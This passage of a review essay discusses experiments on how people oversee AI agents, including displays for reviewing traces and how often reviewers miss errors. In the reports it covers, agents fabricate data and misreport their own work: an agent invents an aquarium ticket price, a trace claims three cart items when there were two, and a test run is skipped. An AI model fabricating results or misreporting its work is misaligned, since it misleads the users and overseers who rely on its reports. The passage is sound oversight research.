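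The lack of a benefit on the main-diagram questions fits poorly with the theory. Readers could answer these questions without opening any box, and each diagram had dozens of activities to hide, so folding should have helped here if it helped anywhere. Perhaps readers of a large flat diagram can ignore what they don't need well enough without folding, as Zugal's participants did with their hands.

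Other factors affected scores at least as much as the folding did. For the first process, participants who read the diagrams on paper scored 6.04 on average, and those who read them on a screen scored 5.47. This gap was wider than the one between the flat and separate versions. The screen versions were static images that readers had to zoom and move around, so a well-designed interactive display might do better. The students also took a test of their knowledge of process modelling. Those in the fifth of six levels got about two more questions right out of 18 than those in the second.

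Experiments with *statecharts*, which show the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them, are no more conclusive. Designers can nest states inside a larger state, much as they put activities inside a sub-process. According to Turetken and colleagues, a series of experiments that Cruz-Lemus and colleagues published in 2009 found that nesting had insignificant or mixed effects, and that understanding got worse as the levels of nesting increased. Zugal's diagrams had only one level of sub-processes and Turetken's had a single layer of closed boxes, but an agent's work can have more levels if the agent uses sub-agents.

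### Why the results conflict

Size explains some of the disagreement. Zugal and colleagues point out that earlier studies with small diagrams found no effect or a negative one, while a study with large diagrams found a benefit. Their own participants' descriptions followed the same pattern. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Turetken's diagrams had about twice as many activities as Zugal's largest, and folding didn't help readers. A long run is a reason to consider folding, but folding may not help.

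Zugal and colleagues put more weight on the type of question. They suggest that studies with positive results probably asked mostly hiding questions, those with negative results mostly fragmentation questions, and inconclusive ones a balance of the two. This is a reasonable guess, but they inferred each study's mix from its results instead of counting its questions, so the explanation could fit any result.

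Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied the questions and kept the diagram the same. In *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024) recorded the eye movements of 46 people as they read a diagram of a logistics process. The diagram had 41 activities in six parts, and participants could open only one part at a time. Each of the eight questions was a statement about how two named activities were related, which participants had to judge correct or incorrect. The two activities were in the same part for four questions and in different parts for the other four.

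| | Both activities in one part | Activities in two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Time per question | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Finding the two activities | 28 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Working out how they are related | 25 seconds | 78 seconds |

Guessing would have produced about 50 per cent correct answers, so 73.9 per cent is roughly halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Participants also rated the questions about two parts as harder, at 1.89 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.62 for questions about one part.

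The last two rows of the table come from the eye-tracking data. Schreiber and colleagues defined search as the time until a participant had looked at both activities, and inference as the time after that. (Only 44 people had usable eye-tracking data, so the two times don't quite add up to the total.) With two parts, search took about one and a half times as long and inference about three times as long. A tool that takes reviewers straight to the relevant steps would therefore remove only part of the extra work, because the larger part comes after the reader has found both steps and has to combine them.

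Data connected the parts of this diagram. For example, when a forklift driver loads a container in one part, the container's state changes to "lifted", which another part requires before it can start. The configuration fault in the library upgrade also depends on a data connection, but it is harder to find because the upgrade's headings don't mention the setting, whereas the logistics diagram labels the container in both places.

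Schreiber and colleagues didn't test a flat version, so they can't say how much of the difficulty came from splitting the diagram. Two distant activities may be harder to relate in any layout. Their result is compatible with Turetken's, even though questions about a single part were the easier ones in Schreiber's experiment and the only ones that splitting the diagram made harder in Turetken's. Schreiber and colleagues compared two types of question in a divided diagram, whereas Turetken and colleagues compared a divided diagram with a flat one. Reading inside one box can be easier than reading across two and still be harder than finding the same activities in a flat diagram, where their surroundings are in view.

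Another likely reason for the conflict is how readers get to the hidden parts. In Turetken's experiment, the outlines grouped related activities much as the closed boxes did, but scores with the outlines didn't differ significantly from scores with the flat version, so grouping itself doesn't seem to have lowered scores. Turetken and colleagues blame the effort of moving between separate views and the loss of the context around each sub-process. For an agent's trace, this favours headings that open in place, with the neighbouring steps still visible, over headings that lead to another page.

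Experts don't necessarily prefer the display that works best. Turetken and colleagues describe a study by Figl and colleagues (2013) in which 15 specialists in process modelling judged different ways of showing sub-processes. The specialists preferred separate views to boxes that open within the main diagram, partly because separate views looked simpler. The study didn't test how well anyone understood the diagrams.

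An experiment with software architecture supports showing several levels together. In *The Impact of Hierarchies on the Architecture-level Software Understandability*, Stevanetic, Javed and Zdun (2015) gave three groups the source code of a large system and a diagram of its components. One group's diagram showed every level, from the broadest components to the smallest, while the second group's showed only the lowest level and the third group's only the highest. When asked to identify parts of the system, people with the full hierarchy named more correct elements and fewer incorrect ones.

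The lowest level alone resembles a flat log and the highest resembles a status board, so the result agrees with Rasmussen's advice to let people move between levels. However, the full hierarchy contained more information than either of the other diagrams, so Stevanetic and colleagues may have measured the value of the extra information as well as of arranging it in levels.

How designers divide a diagram can matter too. In an experiment that Turetken and colleagues also summarise, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) compared diagrams that met five published conditions for good decomposition with diagrams that broke some of them. Readers better understood the diagrams that met all five. One condition is that the parts should have few connections with each other, which comes close to isolation. But this experiment had no flat version either, so it doesn't show whether dividing a diagram is worthwhile.

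Sub-processes don't always reduce effort. *Investigating the Effects of Modularization in Business Process Models*, a study from Ulm University, compared them with other ways of dividing a diagram. In a survey, participants reported a higher *intrinsic cognitive load* with sub-processes, meaning the material itself seemed harder. An eye-tracking study that also recorded correct answers and time found no significant differences.

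### Accurate diagrams and ready-made questions

Readers in all of these experiments could trust the diagrams, though they might misunderstand them. Zugal and colleagues corrected errors in their diagrams before the experiment and made sure that each one contained enough information to answer every question. In Turetken's experiment, two modelling experts checked the diagrams for mistakes in notation, and two experts from the company checked that they described the processes correctly. None of the experiments included a box marked as completed when its main step had never happened, so they provide no evidence about how people cope with a false status.

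The diagrams were also static, and participants used each one repeatedly. Schreiber's participants answered all eight questions about the same six parts, and Zugal's answered eight about each diagram. A person reviewing an agent's work sees a new run each time, with different steps under similar headings, and may read it only once. The reviewer then has to learn where things are for a single decision, while these participants could spread that effort over several questions.

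The most important difference is that the researchers told participants what to look for. Zugal and colleagues observed that people first located the activities named in the question, often marking them with a pencil or a finger, before reasoning about them. A reader who is asked whether "Write code" must come before "Merge fix" knows which two boxes to open, but the developer in the library upgrade has to think of the question herself. If someone asked her about the changed setting, her task would be like those in Schreiber's experiment, and she might well get it right.

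The experiments give evidence about *f* in the earlier calculation, the chance that a reader who opens the details finds the answer there. Schreiber's results fit the earlier assumption that *f* is lower when the answer depends on two parts. The experiments give little evidence about *d*, the chance that a reviewer opens the details at all, because a question about something inside a box gave participants a reason to open it.

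## Experiments with people checking finished agent runs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, when nobody tells them where to look. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

### A made-up price that looked real

Participants in the first study used the product's ordinary trace, which let them collapse the actions under each step of the plan into a short summary. They ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

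Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. These figures combine failures by the person and the agent. They don't measure how often people overlooked errors, because a participant could notice a problem and still not get it fixed.

In the most common error on the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and made up an estimate. This happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

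Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something in it seemed wrong. This catches an absurd total, but an estimated price looks like any other price. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Reading the details didn't always help either. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two.

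### Flowchart, citations or checklist

Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter views and tested them in a second study. Eight of its 12 participants had taken part in the first study. This time, participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, or said they had too little information to tell.

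- **Flowchart:** the main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation:** a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that a correct answer had to meet, and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

In all three designs, clicking on an item showed the relevant screenshots, and the full trace was always available. Each design had its own three runs, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

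| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Time spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 542 seconds |

The order is suggestive, but the flowchart may have had the harder runs, because no run appeared in more than one design. The scoring also differed slightly, as "insufficient information" counted as a correct reply to both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. Chance could also explain the order. The 95% confidence interval for the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification would run from about −2 to 54 points even if all the replies were independent, which they weren't.

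Participants' preferences were also mixed. On average, they ranked the specification first and the full trace last. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would support checking, the full trace came first because of its detail. The flowchart came last, and nobody ranked it first.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often justified it by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." That is a sensible way to judge a plan, but it gives little evidence of how well the agent carried the plan out. An agent can visit the right websites in the right order and misread one of the pages. The headings of the library upgrade would also seem reasonable, since most developers would follow the same steps of installing, adapting and testing.

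Some participants also accepted wrong answers because the display offered a supporting screenshot or citation for each point they could think of. Several didn't look at all the screenshots when a point had more than one.

Still, participants often spotted errors by looking at the process. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant who already knew what the task required saw that the process had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, and rejected the agent's answer. Others became suspicious when the agent did something they wouldn't have done.

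This is also why some people felt lost when a design left out the process. One participant described the context in the specification as "very torn apart". Another said that an early error normally makes everything after it unreliable, but that this was hard to judge from the citation text because it could present the steps in a different order. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

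That resembles the fragmentation in the diagram experiments. Yet people using the specification, who went back to the trace most often, also had the highest detection rate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that losing the context may make people think harder. They didn't test this, and the extra time people spent with the specification could explain the result just as well.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied persuasion with more people, who judged exam answers rather than agent runs. The study had five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each person judged an AI model's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct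 judgment.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this only weakly. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. An argument for the answer raised both, but the four-point increase for wrong answers could easily be chance, with about 100 wrong answers per group. The seven-point drop with arguments on both sides could easily be chance too.

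The stronger evidence comes from participants' ratings of the explanations. Those who found the full reasoning helpful for a problem accepted 87% of the answers, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers when they found the reasoning helpful and about 22% when they didn't. It isn't clear whether helpful reasoning led people to accept answers, because those who had already decided that an answer was right may have rated the reasoning more favourably. Palod and colleagues suspect that people recognise the kind of steps an expert would take and infer that the answer must be right, which is similar to the account of the participant who "could follow a similar process". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two further studies from the same year in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive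 even when its answer was wrong.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the full trace on one screen. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption showed the participant the relevant text and screenshots. The comparison display resembled the ordinary Magentic-UI trace.

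Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with each display, two with right answers and two with wrong ones. They had about five minutes per run and could use a web browser freely. Every run appeared with both displays across the group, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the three designs.

The table gives the results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

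| Measure | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per run | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time per run when participants caught the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed it (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the interval for confidence narrowly excludes zero. It is plausible that people caught errors faster, but the data are also compatible with no time saved. The data on accuracy are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a moderate decline.

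Accuracy rose slightly, from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the checklist. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the checklist. Those two false alarms account for the whole difference in accuracy.

The confidence results may matter more. With the ordinary trace, participants' average confidence was 5.1 when they correctly accepted an answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. A manager could have used this difference by sending every low-confidence acceptance to a second reviewer. With the checklist, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so low confidence was no longer a sign that an accepted answer might be wrong. Participants missed only 11 errors with each display, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

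The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. One participant complained that a tick looked "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect the ticks, but they didn't test a version without them.

Participants tended to check things with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The checklist gave one participant more reasons to trust the results, which they accepted because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

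### A graph of the workflow

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *From Review to Reuse* with a display that, like the flowchart, showed the process. Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and the lines show how operations depend on one another. A user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step.

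Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs with and without the graph. Without it, they had the prompt, a list of completed steps modelled on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and the output. They completed 46 review sessions, 23 in each condition.

The graph helped people understand what the agent had done. On average, participants with the graph recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and 84% of its tools, compared with 66%. They also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. All three differences were statistically significant.

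Participants correctly judged that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. This difference was also significant, but it varied a lot with the type of error.

| What went wrong | Detected without the graph | Detected with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never went to a sheet of their own | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
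| The agent read the existing customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The news and book errors began with faulty prompts, which the agent followed. Both errors were visible in the shape of the graph. One participant saw branches leading to two sheets and said, "There should be a third branch." The CV error was in the content of a document, and no line or box in the graph could reveal it. The difference of one detection for the CV error is too small to mean anything.

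The customer-review error most resembles the configuration fault in the library upgrade, because both lie in a connection between two steps. With the graph, a reviewer could in principle see that no line ran from the old reviews to the filter, but four of six people still missed it. A graph of the library upgrade would help the developer only if the software recorded that the rewritten code depended on the changed setting, and if she noticed the line showing this among many others.

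In ten of the sessions without the graph, participants looked only at the output, and they found the error once. One participant saw three CVs go in and three rows come out, and assumed the task had worked. In the two sessions where participants looked only at the graph, they missed the error.

The most successful participants compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output. They were right in 11 of 13 sessions with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Comparing sources may not have caused their success, since people who already suspected an error had more reason to compare.

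A serious problem with the detection rates is that every run participants reviewed contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore couldn't measure false alarms or separate participants' ability to detect errors (sensitivity) from their readiness to report them (criterion). The graph may just have given people more things to be suspicious of.

Participants without the graph also had much less information. They could see that a step was complete but couldn't open it to inspect its inputs and outputs. The experiment therefore shows that a bare progress list is a poor basis for review, but not that a graph is better than a full log.

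### Having a question to ask

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a summarised view with raw logs. The tool arranges a run in three layers, from the overall plan through the actions to the log of each operation, and marks each action as completed, failed or not started. Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed runs, one using the layers and one using chronological logs, with 20 minutes for each run.

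Participants reported an average of 3.67 failures per run with the layers and 2.25 with the logs, and rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 with the layers and 3.42 with the logs. The advantage was clearest for poor plans and skipped actions. The result for skipped actions is encouraging because the missing test run in the library upgrade was the same kind of fault.

But the developers knew that each run had failed, so they had a reason to keep looking that the developer in the library upgrade doesn't have. Sheng and colleagues also had no answer key, so some of the extra failures may not have been real, although they asked participants for evidence. Developers agreed much more when they used the layers. Of the failures found in a run, 58% were named by all three of its reviewers, compared with 20% when they used the logs. They may have agreed because the failures were real, or because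 the display had marked the same actions as failed for all of them.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, gave eight people prepared questions about finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. With a new visual display, participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing display. Both displays offered the same categories of information. As in the diagram experiments, participants knew what to look for, and they also had guidance on where to find it.

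A better display therefore seems to help most when the reviewer has a specific question or knows that something went wrong. The diagram research similarly found that the effect of folding depended on the question. Trace2Flow's boxes also opened beside the rest of the graph, which avoids some of the switching between views that Turetken and colleagues blamed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that didn't compare displays, gives the best evidence on how often people think of the right question by themselves. Its 36 participants completed short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks and in others contained a *silent defect*, an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them guaranteed nothing more.

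They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They hadn't been idle, as a count of how far they got shows:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
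| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop-off was from checking something to checking something relevant. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but someone had to think of refunds to write that test.

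Nearly everyone in this experiment looked further, but many looked at the wrong thing. This complicates the earlier calculation, which was based only on whether a reviewer opened the details. A summarised view that encouraged people to open more sections wouldn't stop them looking at the wrong thing unless it also helped them decide what to look for.

Participants also took longer when they fixed the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they didn't. Part of this gap is the time the repair took, but the gap is another reason to be wary of a display that mainly makes review faster.

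### Small samples and artificial tasks

Most of these samples are too small to detect the differences that a product team would care about. Raising the share of wrong answers that people catch from 54% to 70% would be a substantial improvement for a new display. A study would need about 140 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if all the answers were independent. The linked checklist was tested on 24, so its failure to improve detection is weak evidence that such checklists don't work.

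The participants were also unusual. Those in Grunde-McLaughlin's study worked for a technology company, and those in Wu's were between 18 and 32 and used agents at least weekly. Experience with the work seems to matter more than experience with agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Familiarity with agents made no detectable difference.

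The runs were short by current standards. In the user study for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing research agents, runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 files and other items. Many participants in the linked-checklist study redid the run in five minutes with a web browser, which nobody could do with a run as long as those in *Atlas*. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think being able to redo the run may have reduced the difference between their two displays, so a good summary could help more in longer runs. A bad one could also do more harm, because the reviewer would have no quick way to check it.

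Researchers prepared or checked the summaries in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin's team wrote the checklists and highlighted the evidence by hand, and Wu's team refined their software on the same tasks that participants later reviewed. An automatic system would make mistakes of its own on unfamiliar runs.

Errors were far more common in the experiments than they would be with a reliable agent. Half of the answers in the linked-checklist study were wrong, as were all of Wu's runs. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence at most. If one success makes people less careful, reviewers who see forty good runs in a row will catch fewer errors than these participants did.

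Real reviewers usually wrote the request themselves and know what they wanted, an advantage that the experiments mostly removed. Most of these participants had to imagine that they had asked for, say, a list of gyms near a park in New York. Someone arranging a real family visit to an aquarium would know at once whether they lived in Washington state, and could catch a wrong assumption about it if the display showed what the agent had assumed.

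## Experiments with views that show the agent's unstated choices

A request never covers everything, so an agent has to make some choices itself. Someone who asks for a web page rarely specifies every colour, and the developer in the library upgrade didn't say what to do if a setting caused a conflict. The agent picks an option, usually without mentioning that there were others. One researcher interviewed for *Atlas* called such choices "forks in the road" and complained that the agent made them by taste, which he thinks it doesn't have. Some designers have tried keeping the overview while also showing a few of these choices.

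### Decisions on cards

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto and Google DeepMind project, began with interviews of 12 regular users of agents about what they did while an agent worked. Ten often watched it to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching felt like wasted time, and most found the traces illegible. One interviewee, who couldn't follow what the agent was doing, said, "I basically trust it." While they waited, eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

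The team then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A small language model reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the emerging work, and lists two kinds of item:

- **Decision cards** name a choice that the agent made and the user's prompt didn't specify, such as a layout or a formula.
- **Explore cards** suggest directions that the user hasn't asked for.

In the paper's example, a user wants an app for organising a shared dinner, and a card shows that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. The user can open the card to see the code behind that choice, and can also ask Sidecar questions. Sidecar can't change the work, so the user has to message the main agent to do that.

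Sixteen people tested Sidecar. Half made short promotional videos with an AI system and half built small web tools. Each person worked for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 without it. The ratings below are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% | not given |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 | not given |
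| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Effort | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.032 |

People stayed with the task and considered more alternatives, but they found the work more demanding. They also noticed more of the choices the agent had made without asking, which is the result that matters most for review. Neither that increase nor the rise in effort is statistically significant after correcting for the survey's 11 questions. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in noticing these choices.

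The interviews afterwards were more encouraging. Six participants said they had noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One, who was building a browser game, saw from the panel what kind of game the agent was making and intervened. Without the panel, the same participant hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

Sidecar didn't shorten the waits, which had a median of 72 seconds with it and 76 without. Any time saved would have to come from less rework, which the study couldn't measure because its sessions had a set length. Nobody scored the finished videos and tools. Dissanayake and colleagues separate *perceived oversight* (how carefully people think they checked), *behavioural oversight* (what they did to check) and *effective oversight* (whether they found and fixed the fault). The Sidecar results cover only the first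 two.

### Seeing a choice and accepting it anyway

A user who sees an agent's choice may just accept it. *Everything but the Software* (2026) describes a randomised study by Anthropic in which 50 analysts worked with an agent on a farming analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the agent's preference on four analytical choices, and the analysts' decisions matched it 86% of the time. If each choice had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Because the preferences were random, the analysts can't have agreed this often only because the agent picked better options. However, the researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences and tested only one model on one task, so people may defer less to agents in ordinary use.

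One participant in *Atlas* reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out the options with reasons. That figure is hard to interpret because the recommendations may have been good. Every participant also said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. Showing people an agent's decisions can therefore lead them to delegate more, which is sensible only if the decisions they see are a fair sample of those the agent made.

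Pu and colleagues counted 28 pieces of text that participants moved from Sidecar to the main agent's message box. Participants sent half of these without further editing. This shows how readily they used Sidecar's text, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants kept or overruled the agent's choices on the decision cards.

Deference should be more of a problem for people who can't easily think of alternatives. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) displays the route an agent took through a data analysis, where several defensible choices at each step can lead to different conclusions. The study recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but lacked the expertise to set up an analysis of all the reasonable combinations themselves. A list of alternatives gives them something they couldn't produce alone, but they also have less knowledge with which to reject the agent's route.

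The Anthropic researchers suggest asking experts for their own view before they see the agent's, or making the best case for each option. A decision card does neither, because it appears after the agent has chosen. *Everything but the Software* proposes recording the alternatives and the person's reasons before they accept a recommendation, but doesn't test this.

### Who picks the choices

An agent makes far more choices than anyone wants to read about, so Sidecar's small model selects which ones to show. It waits until it has enough evidence from the run, shows more items after a longer wait and retires stale ones. During the study it showed 54 decisions and 58 suggestions, and participants opened 40% of these 112 items. Pu and colleagues did not count the important decisions that Sidecar missed.

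A missed decision could do more harm with the panel than without it, since many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. In the library upgrade, the changed setting is the kind of choice that should appear on a decision card. The missing test run would be harder to catch because the model would have to detect something that hadn't happened.

Irrelevant cards cost attention, and relevance depends on the reader. A designer in the study got cards about an algorithm, which she had deliberately left to the agent, when she wanted to know where it had got its spacing and fonts. (An irrelevant card can still be useful. Suggestions about the personalities of cartoon dogs reminded one participant that a restaurant advertisement should end with the logo.)

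Another approach is to ask the programmer before the agent chooses. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a programming assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about the design. In their example, a programmer adding access rules to conference software is asked whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. He then remembers that reviewers shouldn't see the authors' names either. Aporia shows five questions at a time because, in early trials, more overwhelmed people and fewer left them idle. It collects the answers in a list that the programmer can edit.

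Fourteen programmers used both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent, and with Aporia their understanding of the program matched the actual code more closely. But the agent still chooses the questions. The programmer in the example also wants administrators to see everything. Aporia didn't ask about this, so he can add it to the list only because he thinks of it himself.

Another risk of leaving the agent to decide when to ask is that it may recognise that a choice belongs to the user and still make it. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested AI models on 156 invented scenarios and found that every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. This favours having separate software select which choices to raise with the user, though a second model can miss things too.

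### A map with error markers

A simpler way to select is to show whatever failed. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries because the summaries described actions without giving evidence. The team's tool, VibeTrace, therefore draws a map of the run from recorded actions. Each action is a box, branches show work done by sub-agents, and failed actions are red. Clicking a box takes the user to the matching part of the conversation and record.

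In the first of two user studies, 20 people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five with the map and five with the coding tool's ordinary text log. With the map, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant. As in the diagram experiments, the questions told participants what to look for. Several were about the location or cause of an error, and the map's red boxes make errors easy to find.

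Eight expert users then tried VibeTrace on two set tasks and on their own projects. They gave it an average of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Judging by cursor movements, six of them spent most of their time on the map. The study didn't compare VibeTrace with another display or count the errors users missed, so its individual cases are more informative than its scores.

One expert had asked an agent to compare two ways of building an interface and present the results as a web page. The map showed three red boxes. One marked a search request that a tool had refused, which was harmless because later searches worked. The other two helped to explain why there was no web page. The agent had no permission to use the tool for writing files. The red boxes led the expert to the problem, but he learned its cause from a written summary in the last box instead of working through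 the steps. The interviewed users distrusted this kind of text.

In another case, an agent built an app for suggesting meals and chose a visual style that the user disliked. No action had failed, so nothing was marked in red, and he noticed the problem when he saw the result. He then used the map to go back to the point just before development began, kept the earlier planning, and told the agent to agree the design with him first. VibeTrace stored this correction as an instruction, and on a later project the agent asked about the style before it built anything.

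The fixed rule has an advantage over a model's selection because users can know exactly what red means. It also makes the gaps predictable. In the library upgrade, the setting change and the text searches succeeded, so they would not be red, and the test run that never happened would have no box. The developer would see a map with no red marks, which might reassure her as much as three completed headings.

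### Preventing problems and correcting them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four overall strategies for supervising agents, rather than single displays. The strategies differed in how users divided the work with the agent and how closely they were involved, and 48 participants used them to supervise agents on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than how successfully they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

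Preventing faults is still valuable. In the earlier calculation, the reader of full logs accepted six faulty runs per 100. If planning halved the number of faulty runs, that reader would accept three per 100, though the remaining faults would be just as hard to catch. Chen and colleagues' interviews suggest that a stop button isn't enough, because people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment.

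People can also avoid trouble without recognising it. *Dark patterns* are designs that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a subscription ticked by default. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants fell for them less often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent that operated the screen, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Yet they reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people who worked alone. They seem to have become more willing to stop rather than better at spotting dark patterns, and this left some tasks unfinished. The display may have made the patterns harder to notice, since eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions and often missed something.

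### From a claim to its evidence

Views that link claims to evidence start from the agent's report and let the reader jump from a sentence to the action that supports it. Suppose the developer in the library upgrade sends the agent back to run the tests, and the log continues:

| Action | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 61 | Ran all the tests: 45 passed, 3 failed |
| 62 | Edited the payment code |
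| 63 | Ran all the tests: 48 passed, 0 failed |
| 64 | Edited the release notes |

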